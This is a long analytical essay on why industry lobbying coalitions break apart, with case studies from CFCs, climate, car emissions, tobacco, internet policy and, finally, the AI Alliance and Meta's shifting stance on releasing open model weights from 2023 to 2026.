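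The Alliance continued after the dispute ended. It praised the EPA's rule carrying out the treaty and changed its name. Under its new name, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy (2002) described itself as nearly 200 businesses that relied on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. By 1989 it was already warning governments not to hurry limits on those substitutes. The producers soon disagreed about the substitutes too, because the British producer ICI had chosen a different mix of them and told its government that an early switch to the cleaner kind was feasible. DuPont urged the EPA in 1991 to end CFCs sooner, but it was still making them in 1995, partly because the US government had asked it to.

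### Climate: the Global Climate Coalition

DuPont also belonged for a time to the Global Climate Coalition. The National Association of Manufacturers set it up in June 1989, a year after the climate scientist James Hansen told Congress that global warming had begun. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, counted 16 member organisations at the start, 43 a month later and a peak of 79 in June 1991. Membership then ranged from 45 to 70. On average, electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up about 45 percent of members, and oil and gas about 15 percent. Dues were modest, between $2,500 and $10,000 per company in 1994.

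The members asked governments to rely on voluntary measures and reject mandatory cuts in emissions. They argued throughout that the science was uncertain, that the cuts would cost too much, and that developing countries had to be included. For several years this worked. The United Nations climate treaty of 1992 contained no binding cuts, and the Clinton administration's 1993 plan relied on voluntary action.

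The position became harder to defend in December 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. That month the coalition's own scientists advised it that almost all the sceptics' arguments were false. The coalition kept using them, and in 1996 it took part in a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the panel's conclusion. Delegates to that year's climate negotiations endorsed the panel's report anyway.

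BP, the British oil company, was the first well-known member to leave the Global Climate Coalition. Brulle dates its exit to October 1996, but some newspapers put it in 1997. *Ford Announces Its Withdrawal From Global Climate Coalition* (Bradsher, 1999), for example, reported in December 1999 that BP and Shell had left two years earlier. *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?* (van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies, 2001) places the withdrawal in 1996 and describes a May 1997 speech by BP's chief executive, John Browne, as the more visible break, which would explain the two dates. In the speech, at Stanford, Browne argued that companies should act once society took the possibility of a human cause of climate change seriously, without waiting for proof. "He's out of the church," a person in the oil industry told the Los Angeles Times for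 its article *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*.

A BP adviser told van den Hove and colleagues that the company was responding to European governments, to a possible shrinking of the oil market, to its employees and to the value of a good reputation. A policy analyst added that if courts ever held oil companies responsible for climate damage, BP could show that it had acted early. Others thought BP's response was mostly marketing. William O'Keefe, who had chaired the coalition, said that apart from BP's internal scheme for trading emission permits, BP and ExxonMobil were doing much the same things. Greenpeace compared the $20 million a year that BP spent on solar energy with the more than $4 billion it spent on oil exploration and production.

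BP's conduct was more mixed than its admirers or critics suggested. It set a target of cutting its emissions by 10 percent from their 1990 level by 2010. It remained in the American Petroleum Institute, an oil trade association that had fought the same climate policies and that BP had good commercial reasons not to leave. But it defected in a small way by forbidding the institute to spend BP's dues on that fight.

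BP's exit did not weaken the coalition's lobbying. In July 1997, nine months later, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The coalition had helped to gather support for the resolution. That autumn, the coalition and allied trade associations ran an advertising campaign that Brulle estimates cost $13 million. The United States agreed to the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 anyway, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate. The coalition then tried to raise money for another campaign and failed. One of its officials told Brulle that most members thought the Senate was already enough of a barrier to the treaty. An official also recalled that many American firms expected the treaty would never be ratified and turned their attention elsewhere.

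The largest wave of departures followed. Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, the electric utility Southern Company and General Motors (GM) left between early December 1999 and mid-March 2000, according to Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*. The Climate Investigations Center counted nine corporate exits from 1996 to 2000, including two carmakers and one chemical company, but this is probably too low. Dunn names three carmakers, and other reports name two chemical companies, DuPont (edie, *The stage is set for US to resume leadership*) and Dow (Christian Science Monitor, *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming*), so the total was at least eleven.

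Ford left publicly because membership had become a liability. A company that only thought the threat had passed could have ignored the coalition without leaving. Ford was developing hydrogen cars, and a spokesman described membership as "something of an impediment" to its environmental aims. Campaigners and shareholder resolutions had been pressing companies to leave, and the coalition blamed Ford's exit on misinformation from fringe environmental groups. The treaty's approaching defeat reduced what each member could still gain from the coalition, while bad publicity increased the harm of belonging to it. The approaching defeat cannot explain the exit of BP, which left more than a year before Kyoto, but it helps explain why so many others left within four months.

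In March 2000 the coalition reorganised to include only trade associations. (Brulle gives 2001 in another passage, but the earlier date matches the last departures.) An oil or power company could now be represented through its association without appearing on the list, so the change in membership is weak evidence of how many firms still opposed climate rules. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. The talking points for a White House meeting with the coalition that June included the line "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." By then the coalition was nearly defunct, and on 29 January 2002 it announced that it had disbanded, having got what it wanted. New industry coalitions used its methods in later fights over climate law, which suggests that its members had more often paused their opposition than given it up.

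### Climate again: the US Climate Action Partnership

Some companies that had left the Global Climate Coalition later called for a law to limit emissions. In January 2007 BP's American arm and DuPont joined eight other companies, including General Electric, Caterpillar and the utility Duke Energy, and four environmental organisations to launch the US Climate Action Partnership. The group asked Congress to cap national emissions, let companies trade permits, and cut emissions by 60 to 80 percent by mid-century. Shell, GM and the oil company ConocoPhillips joined later that year.

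The members had agreed on a cap before anyone had decided how to divide the permits. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed, by 219 votes to 212, a bill that divided them. It gave roughly a third to the electricity sector, largely for the benefit of its customers, and about 2 percent to oil refiners, who were also responsible for the emissions from the fuel they sold. A refiner could therefore support a cap in principle and still expect to lose heavily under this one. That summer the American Petroleum Institute organised rallies against the bill. BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell belonged to both the institute and the partnership, which closely fits the definition of hedging, although Shell declined to take part in the rallies.

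In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar let their memberships in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership lapse. ConocoPhillips objected that the legislation treated refiners and transport unfairly, BP said it could pursue its aims better on its own, and Caterpillar said it preferred to concentrate on technology. None of them rejected the idea of an emissions cap. Their stated reasons are hard to test because the bill was already in trouble. A Republican had won a Senate seat in Massachusetts the month before, depriving the Democrats of the sixtieth vote they needed to overcome a filibuster. A company that leaves a failing coalition saves its membership dues and gives up little, so the timing fits both a dispute over permits and a loss of hope that the bill would pass. Senate leaders dropped the bill in July, and the partnership faded from public view.

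Yandle's account of alliances between moral and commercial partners suggests that the coalition would split once the permits had been divided. Electric utilities got good terms in the House bill and stayed, while the oil companies with the worst terms had the most reason to leave. But Shell also stayed, so the treatment of refiners cannot be the whole explanation.

### Car emissions: the split over California

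American carmakers accepted stricter federal limits in 2011, when the Obama administration negotiated standards that would rise to a nominal 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. In early 2017 their two main trade associations asked the new Trump administration to reopen those standards. They wanted more time, more flexibility and a single national rule. California has long been able to ask the federal government for permission to set its own, stricter limits, and other states may copy them. Together, the states using California's limits accounted for about a third of new car sales.

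The administration offered more than the carmakers had asked for. In 2018 it proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level and to cancel California's permission to set its own. The carmakers now risked years of litigation and perhaps two sets of rules. In June 2019 seventeen of them urged President Trump to resume negotiations with the state. When he did not, the coalition divided. In July Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced that they had agreed with California to improve their fleets by 3.7 percent a year, which was slower than Obama's rule required but much stricter than the proposed freeze.

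In October 2019, GM, Toyota, Fiat Chrysler and several other carmakers asked to join the litigation on the administration's side, arguing that only the federal government should set fuel-economy standards. Some of them had more to lose from strict limits than Honda or Ford did, especially GM and Fiat Chrysler, which depended on pickups and large sport utility vehicles. The split was also partly due to different judgements about the courts and the next election, since Ford and its partners would be protected if California won, and GM and its partners if it lost. A separate agreement on emissions also carried a legal risk for a time, because the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies that had made a deal with California. It closed the investigation a few months later without bringing a case.

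Joe Biden won the presidential election of November 2020 after promising to restore California's powers. On 23 November, less than three weeks after the election, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, announced that the company was withdrawing from the litigation and invited the other carmakers to do the same. Days earlier, GM had raised its planned spending on electric and self-driving cars to $27 billion. Nissan withdrew within two weeks, and Toyota, Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler's successor) and the remaining carmakers withdrew in early February 2021.

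GM's investment was real, and the company would not have planned it in three weeks. Its interests had been moving towards stricter rules for some time. But the election explains why it changed sides when it did, because the federal government would no longer defend the position GM had joined. The alignment with California that followed GM's 2020 letter also lasted less than five years. By 2025, with Donald Trump back in office and electric cars selling more slowly than planned, GM was lobbying Congress to cancel California's rule requiring a rising share of new cars to be electric, and Congress did so that spring.

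### Tobacco: Liggett and Philip Morris

When BP broke with the oil industry in 1997, environmentalists compared it, according to the Los Angeles Times, to a break that had shaken the tobacco industry two months before. The cigarette makers had stayed united longer than any of the other industries here. From 1954 they jointly paid for research and publicity that questioned whether smoking caused disease, and from 1958 the Tobacco Institute lobbied for them. They opposed federal regulation of cigarettes and shared a policy of refusing to settle smokers' lawsuits. In April 1994 the heads of seven companies, including Liggett, the smallest of the five big cigarette makers, told a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

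State lawsuits made the tobacco companies more likely to lose in court. Mississippi sued the industry in 1994 for the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In court, the companies could blame an individual smoker for choosing to smoke, but they couldn't say the same of a state that had paid the medical bills. Leaked documents also showed that company scientists had long understood nicotine's effects. Liggett, which had about 2 percent of the market and much less money for lawyers than its rivals, settled in March 1996 with five states and with the lawyers in a large class action. It was the first cigarette maker to agree to pay to end such cases.

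In March 1997 Liggett went further and settled with 22 states. It acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and heart disease and that nicotine is addictive, agreed to pay a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years, and promised to help the states against the other companies. It also handed over internal documents, including records of joint legal discussions that its rivals went to court to keep secret.

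Liggett's owner, the financier Bennett LeBow, had a business reason to settle. At the time of the first settlement he was trying to win control of RJR Nabisco, the parent of a much larger cigarette maker, and could offer its shareholders a way out of the lawsuits. In November 1998 the four largest makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Liggett joined that agreement on unusually good terms. It pays only on sales above a fixed market share of about 1.65 percent, so it can sell cigarettes more cheaply than companies that pay on every pack.

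Philip Morris broke with its rivals around 2000, when it began to support regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. It sold about half of all American cigarettes, mainly under the Marlboro brand. The company negotiated the terms of a law with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group, and Congress passed it in June 2009. The law gave the agency power over the contents and marketing of cigarettes, restricted advertising, and required companies to obtain clearance for products not on the market by February 2007.

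Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest makers after Philip Morris, opposed the bill, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Limits on advertising make it harder for a small brand to take customers from a famous one, and limits on new products favour a company whose old products already sell best, so this is plausibly a case of raising rivals' costs. After the law passed, Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued to overturn its marketing restrictions, while Philip Morris did not. Yet health groups had wanted many of the same restrictions for decades, and Philip Morris also hoped a regulator would make its legal and public position more predictable.

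### When the market leader leaves, and when a marginal firm does

Liggett and Philip Morris left the same coalition for opposite reasons, and their size explains much of the difference. With 2 percent of sales, Liggett could expect about 2 percent of whatever the industry gained by holding out against the states, but one large verdict might have bankrupted it. It had little to lose by leaving, and it could offer the states documents and admissions that could help them win against the other companies. Philip Morris had half of the industry's gains to protect, so it had reason to leave only when it could help write a rule that would let it keep at least half of the market.

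A leader's departure therefore tends to change the rule as well as the coalition. DuPont's call for a phase-out gave its customers reason to look for other chemicals, and the head of the EPA called it "an unmistakable signal" that alternatives could soon be available. The French producer Atochem, which had opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, came to support it within months of its signing. GM had a smaller share of its market than DuPont had, but all the other carmakers left the litigation within about ten weeks of GM's withdrawal. In both cases the rest of the industry had lost the member whose resistance made the common position credible.

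A marginal firm can damage a coalition by leaving if it brings something useful to the other side, but not merely by withdrawing its money or its name. BP was one of the largest oil companies, yet it was marginal in a coalition that drew nearly half of its members from utilities, coal, steel and railways. The Senate's unanimous vote came after BP had left. BP's exit mattered because it gave campaigners an oil company to quote. Liggett, a much smaller business, did far more damage to its former allies because it had evidence that they could not take back.

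These two kinds of exit call for different questions from a lawmaker. If the leader changes sides, its support may hold for as long as the rule protects its position, so the rule's clauses deserve more attention than the announcement: who must seek approval, whose existing products are exempt, and what a small competitor would pay. If a marginal firm changes sides, the first thing to examine is the terms of its own deal. The states exempted Liggett from most of the 1998 payments in return for its help. Once the documents were public, anyone could check them, whatever LeBow had wanted in return.

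## How internet companies' coalitions came apart

The companies in the Internet Association, which lobbied in Washington from 2012 to 2021, had much less in common than Ford and General Motors, which both sold cars, or Liggett and Philip Morris, which both sold cigarettes. Google relied on advertising, Netflix on subscriptions, and Amazon on retail and cloud computing. The smaller members, as Bloomberg noted, included Ancestry.com and the home-cleaning company Handy. In the older industries, companies usually left a coalition because their business or the politics had changed. Some of the internet companies had conflicting interests from the day they joined, but the conflict came out only when Congress drafted a particular bill.

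### Legal immunity and the sex-trafficking bills

Internet companies set up the Internet Association soon after the fight over the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill. In the launch statement, its president, Michael Beckerman, described the members as "fierce competitors" who needed a unified voice. The members promised to protect internet freedom, foster innovation and growth, and empower users, goals that hardly any technology company would oppose. Associations Now (2012) quoted a more specific part of the platform, which stated that companies that carry other people's posts "must not be held liable" for what users write and do.

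That immunity came from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Before then, a company that moderated its users' posts risked being held liable for them. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* describes two lawsuits over defamatory posts. In 1991 a court ruled that CompuServe was not responsible, because it did not review what its users wrote. A few years later another court held Prodigy responsible because it moderated its site. Section 230 removed this penalty for moderating. Someone who finds a defamatory post about themselves can sue its author but generally not the website.

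Some of the association's members needed the immunity more than others. Reddit and Yelp could hardly operate without users' posts, while Netflix chose everything it showed. Large companies could also pay lawyers to fight cases that might ruin a small one. These differences mattered little while nobody in Congress was seriously trying to change the law.

Members of Congress tried to narrow Section 230 in 2017, after a Senate investigation of Backpage, a classified advertising site. Investigators found that Backpage had deleted incriminating words such as "teenage" from sex ads and then published the ads anyway. Backpage had also used Section 230 to defeat a lawsuit by women who said they had been trafficked as teenagers. In April Representative Ann Wagner introduced a bill to lift the immunity of platforms that facilitated trafficking. In August Senators Rob Portman and Richard Blumenthal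 introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, which would let victims and state attorneys general sue such platforms. The Internet Association's *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act* (2017) called the Senate bill "overly broad".

The first technology companies to back the bill had little to lose from it. Oracle, which sells business software and cloud services, endorsed it on 6 September. Fortune's *Oracle Breaks With Tech Industry on Online Human Trafficking Bill* (2017) pointed out that Oracle, unlike Google, did not run a platform where users share content. In its letter, Oracle attacked companies that "cynically sell advertising", a description that fitted Google, which Oracle had sued over the Android phone system. Hewlett Packard Enterprise backed the bill on 18 September, the day before the Senate hearing, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's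 office. Common Dreams (2018) named IBM as another early backer whose business did not rely heavily on Section 230.

The Internet Association switched to supporting the human trafficking bill on Friday 3 November, according to the Jamaica Observer's *US tech firms back Bill on human trafficking* (2017). Its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise* credited "important changes" to the text. Congress did move away from wording that might have made a site liable merely for knowing that it carried ads of a certain kind, though legal scholars doubt that the final law avoids such liability. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, endorsed the bill the following Tuesday, according to TheBlaze's *Facebook and other tech companies reverse course* (2017). Although the association announced its support first, Brookings, citing the New York Times, traces its change to Facebook,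 which had reversed its position after a rough reception at Senate hearings on Russian election interference. DuPont probably led its own industry's coalition to a new position in much the same way in 1986.

Techdirt's *Facebook's Policy Team Steamrolled On FOSTA By Sheryl Sandberg's Personal Priorities* (2018) collected differing accounts of Facebook's motive for supporting the bill. Congressional staff and industry officials told the New York Times that Facebook hoped to repair its relations with both parties. Bloomberg's sources said Sandberg had gone against the company's policy team after women in Washington lobbied her personally. Executives at smaller companies believed Facebook wanted a law it could survive and they could not. The timing fits the first account best, and the second is compatible with it. The third is a guess by competitors, and by the end of 2018 Facebook itself faced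 a lawsuit under the new law.

The smaller companies may still have been right about the law's effect. Suppose defending lawsuits under the law cost a platform $20 million a year. That would have been about 0.05 percent of Facebook's 2017 revenue of roughly $40 billion, but about 4.5 percent of the revenue of Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts. Facebook would attract more lawsuits than Etsy, so the real gap would be narrower. Still, the law could have burdened Facebook much less than Etsy even if Facebook meant Etsy no harm.

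Only two senators voted against the final bill, known as FOSTA, and President Trump signed it in April 2018. Two days after the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads rather than risk its other services. Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, stopped serving a social network for sex workers, and its general counsel called FOSTA "a very bad law".

Politico's *CTRL-ALT-Delete?* (2021) credited the association with brokering a version of the law that was friendlier to technology companies. Two of its executives argued that something worse had been coming, according to Techdirt's *The Internet Industry's Most High Profile, But Least Successful, Trade Group Dissolves* (2021). But congressional staff told Techdirt that they had been close to a much better text. Either way, the bill's supporters could now say that the technology industry backed them, and many of the association's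 smaller members were furious.

### How the association closed

Some of those smaller companies organised separately. Insurance Journal's *Tech Firms Form Coalition to Defend Internet Liability Shield Law* (2020) reported that at least 16 organisations, including Etsy, Reddit, Snap and Cloudflare, launched Internet Works in December 2020 to defend Section 230. By then Facebook had signalled that it could accept modest changes to the law. Several founders of Internet Works also stayed in the Internet Association. These companies had one position on Section 230, and they paid Internet Works to argue for it because the Internet Association might not.

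The association had decided in 2012 not to lobby on competition policy. Yelp had complained to regulators about Google for years, and Spotify and Yelp stood to gain from rules that would hurt Google or Amazon. When a House committee approved six antitrust bills in June 2021, the association issued no statement. It took no position even on a bill that would have made it easier for users to move their data between platforms.

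The Internet Association's biggest funders needed it least because they had their own lobbyists. Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft each paid between $800,000 and $1 million a year, according to Politico, so they supplied roughly a third or more of its revenue of about $10 million. In Axios' *The fractured tech lobby's uphill battles* (2021), a congressional aide said that anyone who wanted to get something done would "call up the companies directly". Microsoft and Uber left in November 2021, and on 15 December the board voted to close the association. A person familiar with the decision told Axios' *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (2021) that Microsoft's departure had caused a financial crisis and that paralysis on big policy questions had already hampered the association.

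Poor management probably hastened the association's end. It had gone nearly a year without a permanent head before Dane Snowden became chief executive in February 2021. When Politico interviewed current and former employees that July, nine people blamed the association's troubles partly on him. A fifth of its 24 staff had resigned since the beginning of June. But the split over Section 230 came before Snowden took over, as the smaller companies had launched Internet Works two months earlier.

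Internet Works had 18 members when it became a formal trade association in 2024, according to Axios (2024). Its purpose is narrower than the Internet Association's was, and its members have more similar interests in it. Axios noted that the largest companies also were not asking for repeal of Section 230, but were much more willing to accept changes because they had the resources to cope with them.

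### Net neutrality: Google in 2010 and Netflix in 2017

Growth can also divide companies that once wanted the same rule. Net neutrality is the principle that broadband providers should treat all internet traffic alike, without blocking or slowing particular services or charging them for faster delivery. A new video service has good reason to want this rule, because it can't afford to pay for faster delivery and has too few viewers for a broadband provider to worry about their complaints. Once it has grown, it may have enough money and viewers to need the rule less.

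Google campaigned for net neutrality for years alongside smaller companies, then worked out a compromise with Verizon, one of the largest American broadband and mobile providers. They issued shared principles in October 2009, sent a joint filing to the Federal Communications Commission, and released a proposal on 9 August 2010, published as Google's *A joint policy proposal for an open Internet* (2010). The proposal would have barred providers from slowing or blocking traffic on ordinary broadband lines, or charging to prioritise it. The Washington Times (2010) reported that it would still have let providers charge extra for premium services, such as remote medical monitoring, on dedicated networks separate from the public internet. According to PBS NewsHour's *Google and Verizon* (2010), the proposal treated wireless broadband as not yet ready for net neutrality.

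Google had a business reason to accept the wireless exemption. Verizon had been selling Android phones since November 2009, and Google needed mobile networks to promote them. This is only circumstantial evidence of Google's motives. Google called the proposal a "principled compromise", and its telecoms counsel, Richard Whitt, complained of inaccurate coverage in a second post answering critics (Google, 2010). Google may also have accepted a weaker deal because a court had cast doubt in April 2010 on the FCC's power to enforce net neutrality. Whatever the reason, the compromise was safer for Google than for a start-up, since Google could have paid for premium delivery if it became important. In December 2010 the FCC adopted its own rules, which also treated wireless more lightly, and Verizon sued to overturn them.

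Netflix's change is easier to follow because the company explained it. Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, had supported the stronger net neutrality rules that the FCC adopted in 2015. But Techdirt's *Netflix Is No Longer Worried About Net Neutrality* (2017) reported that by early 2017 the company was telling shareholders that weaker rules were unlikely to hurt its American profit margins, because it was now popular enough to keep its relations with broadband providers stable. In May, Fortune (2017) reported, Hastings told an interviewer that Netflix was "big enough to get the deals we want". Consumerist's *Netflix Doesn't Care As Much About Net Neutrality Anymore* (2017) quoted him more fully, including his view that neutrality was really important for "the Netflix of ten years ago", for society and for entrepreneurs.

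A broadband provider that slowed Netflix's videos would have annoyed few customers in 2007, when Netflix had only just begun streaming, but millions by 2017. Netflix therefore had less to gain from winning the fight over net neutrality. Its odds of winning had also fallen, since Hastings expected the Trump administration to unwind the rules regardless of opposition. The company's explanation to shareholders was about its popularity, which suggests that bargaining power mattered at least as much as pessimism.

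Netflix didn't change its stated position. After the interview caused confusion, it announced in June 2017 that it would "never outgrow the fight" and directed people to a day of protest on 12 July. Fortune (2017) suggested that the company might not have wanted Wall Street to think that it depended on the rules. Investors would have been glad to hear that it didn't, but many customers would have wanted to hear that Netflix was still fighting for net neutrality. An observer who checked only its public position would have missed the change. When the FCC voted to repeal the rules in December 2017, Netflix spoke of "a longer legal battle", according to Fortune's *Netflix CEO Reed Hastings* (2018). The Internet Association announced in January 2018 that it would join the litigation, according to Fortune (2017), two months after its members had fallen out over the sex-trafficking bill.

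### Microsoft, Google and a truce that ran out

Microsoft first complained to the European Commission about Google's search business in March 2011, according to PYMNTS. It also backed FairSearch and ICOMP, two groups that pressed for antitrust action against Google. Techdirt's *Just After EU Goes After Google For Antitrust* (2016) called both Microsoft front groups. According to Redmond Channel Partner (2016), Microsoft accused Google of blocking YouTube content on Windows phones and ran advertisements claiming that Google had "Scroogled" its users.

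Both companies then appointed new chief executives, Satya Nadella at Microsoft and Sundar Pichai at Google, who ended their legal disputes. In September 2015 the companies settled their 18 patent lawsuits, as Entrepreneur's *Microsoft and Google Withdraw All Regulatory Complaints Against Each Other* (2016) reported. In April 2016 they withdrew their regulatory complaints. They had also agreed not to sue or complain to regulators without first trying to resolve the dispute at the highest level, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft and Google end six-year truce on legal battles*. Microsoft attributed its withdrawal to "changing legal priorities" and said it had left FairSearch and ICOMP, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft agrees to stop complaining to authorities about Google* reported.

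FairSearch and ICOMP lost Microsoft, their most powerful backer, because it had made a deal with Google, the company they were campaigning against. Nothing suggests that Microsoft had come to approve of Google's conduct. The European Commission said that neither the number nor the identity of complainants affected its analysis, and it still fined Google €2.4 billion over shopping searches in 2017 and €4.3 billion over Android in 2018.

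The truce lasted almost six years. Early in 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia rather than obey a law that would make it pay news publishers. Microsoft, which owned the rival search engine Bing, supported the publishers, and its president, Brad Smith, criticised Google before Congress in March. In mid-April the two companies let the agreement lapse. Some people at Microsoft thought that Google had gained more from it. Microsoft had hoped to run Android apps on Windows computers, but the agreement had not made this possible. Antitrust investigators were also scrutinising Google and largely leaving Microsoft alone, so Microsoft had less to fear from a renewed fight and more to gain. NDTV wrote that the lapse left both companies free to step up their lobbying against each other.

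The truce was not an industry coalition, because the two companies took no common public position. But it explains Microsoft's lack of complaints about Google between 2016 and 2021, which a regulator might have taken as a sign that the two had no disputes. Microsoft had in fact promised to raise any disputes with Google privately first. Seven months after the truce ended, Microsoft left the Internet Association, where both companies were among the largest contributors. No source links the two events, though a company preparing to lobby against Google had one less reason to pay for lobbying alongside it.

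### The case for associations whose members disagree

Lee Drutman, a political scientist who studies corporate lobbying, says in Overly's *Internal divides cloud tech industry's antitrust defense* that broad associations have strategic value because lawmakers are more likely to respond to a united industry than to a divided one. On this view, a split over one bill does not necessarily mean that an association has failed. The Internet Association would have had very few members if it had required agreement on everything. Its silence on antitrust let Google share a lobby with Yelp, and Amazon with eBay, for years, so they could go to court together over net neutrality.

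The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) also kept its distance from the antitrust debate, and it survived. In July 2019 its chief executive published a warning against excessively broad investigations. Members of its executive committee, which included companies that were not under investigation, such as IBM and Oracle, then urged the staff to go no further in defending the four giants. The Computer and Communications Industry Association engaged in the debate and also survived. Its president, Ed Black, told Overly that it had worked on competition policy for 47 years and had sometimes lost members over its positions.

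An association can therefore survive while avoiding a divisive subject. The Internet Association was in more trouble than ITI because the subject it avoided had become the main threat to its largest members, and because its members no longer agreed on Section 230, which it had existed to defend. A former industry executive told Axios that technology companies had liked having many associations and choosing one for each issue, and that this had worked until the public turned against them.

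The members could all support "internet freedom" until each had to calculate what a draft bill would cost it, as members of the US Climate Action Partnership had to do with the House climate bill. A legislator would have learned little about Etsy's view from the association's endorsement of the sex-trafficking bill. By 2021 congressional aides were telling Politico that they usually asked large technology companies directly for their views.

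## Alliances for open AI models, from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, IBM, Meta and more than 50 partners founded the AI Alliance to support "open innovation", a goal almost as hard to oppose as internet freedom. Sriram Raghavan, a vice-president for AI research at IBM, told Lazzaro that the group had not yet defined "open" and wanted a working group to look for a definition. By the end of 2026, almost every large AI company had publicly backed open models, but no frontier developer among them had published its best model.

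### What became of the AI Alliance

Of the 57 organisations on the AI Alliance's founding list, 26 were companies. Most of the others were universities, research institutes and public bodies such as NASA. The members planned to work on benchmarks, safety tools, teaching materials and software for AI chips. Three of them, AMD, Intel and Cerebras, compete with Nvidia in selling chips, which may help explain why Nvidia did not join.

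Commentators saw the membership list as a sign that the industry was divided. Ausick (2023), in *IBM (IBM), Meta Platforms (META) Are AI’s Good Guys*, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies missing from it. WRAL TechWire quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said that Meta and IBM contributed hugely to open source and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft contributed much less.

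Joining the AI Alliance required very little. Members would run their own projects and could take part in other members' projects, and Weiss reported that the organisers were still working out how to govern the group. No member had to publish a model, so a company could close its models without breaking any promise to the alliance. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said at the launch that the shared tools would help "whether models are shared openly or not".

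In June 2025 the group, which by then had more than 180 members, reorganised as two non-profits, one for research and education and one for advocacy. The AI Alliance (2025) announced that Anthony Annunziata of IBM would co-chair both boards with an unnamed representative of Meta. An early version of the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed the holder of Meta's seats as "To be announced". A later version lists nobody from Meta on either board, although it includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had left Meta and now advises the AI Alliance on science. The most recent version does not list Annunziata on either board.

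Meta may have lost interest in the AI Alliance, but the evidence is weak. The Alliance's page for its advocacy arm still lists Meta second among the members, after IBM. A company can leave a board seat empty for many reasons, and neither Meta nor the Alliance announced a departure.

The AI Alliance kept growing without visible leadership from Meta. By the summer of 2026 it had 205 member organisations in 29 countries, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. In April it had launched Project Tapestry, in which organisations in different countries train a model together without pooling their data. In the first trial, four sites in India, Australia and the United States exchanged only model weights (AI Alliance, *Frontier · Sovereign AI*). LeCun argued for the project on the grounds that open weights alone do not let outsiders take part in the first and largest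 stage of training. The project appeals to governments and universities that could not build a frontier model on their own, but is less useful to Meta, which can.

The advocacy arm, meanwhile, has become a more conventional lobby. It charges dues, plans to brief Congress and the administration, and warns prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". The AI Alliance's *Blog* (2026) shows that by April 2026 the group had urged lawmakers to rethink New York's RAISE Act, a state measure on the safety of frontier models. IBM was still working with it that November, when the company helped publish a design for Indian AI infrastructure. Judged by membership, the AI Alliance has lasted well. However, most of its members use or study open models, and the one founder that had released a leading open model seems to be taking little part.

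### Meta's changes of course

Meta changed its position on openness several times between 2023 and 2026, at different points in its competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use (Confino 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous November, and Meta had nothing as popular. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted how people could use it, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

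Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the economics a year later in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source* includes the central passage, in which he wrote that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model" and that releasing Llama therefore did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's. He gave this as one reason closed providers lobbied governments against open source. He also wanted Meta to have the best technology without depending on a competitor, which the technology writer Siegler considered the main point. Zuckerberg's example of such dependence was Apple, whose rules had stopped Meta from shipping some features.

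According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), sceptics gave the less flattering explanation that Meta had come late to AI and hoped a free model would open up the competition. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that sells no models loses no sales by giving one away, while its rivals may lose customers. Both also imply that Meta would reconsider giving its models away if it built one that it wanted to sell.

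Zuckerberg first publicly hesitated about open models in July 2025, about six weeks after the AI Alliance had announced Meta's board seats. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) thought this might mean Meta was preparing to release less. By then, according to the AI vendor Cliprise, reviewers had panned Meta's Llama 4 models as weaker than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had responded by hiring on a huge scale and putting Alexandr Wang in charge of a new laboratory.

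Wang's team spent nine months building a new family of models. It released the first, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights closed. Meta put the model in its AI app and planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Meta's services together reach more than 3 billion people.

Meta signed the open letter in defence of open weights in late July, while its best model was still closed. On 10 August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg wrote that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He opposed restricting foreign open models and asked Washington to remove hurdles that held back American ones. By then, open models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were close to the American frontier, and Meta had no current open flagship to compete with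 them.

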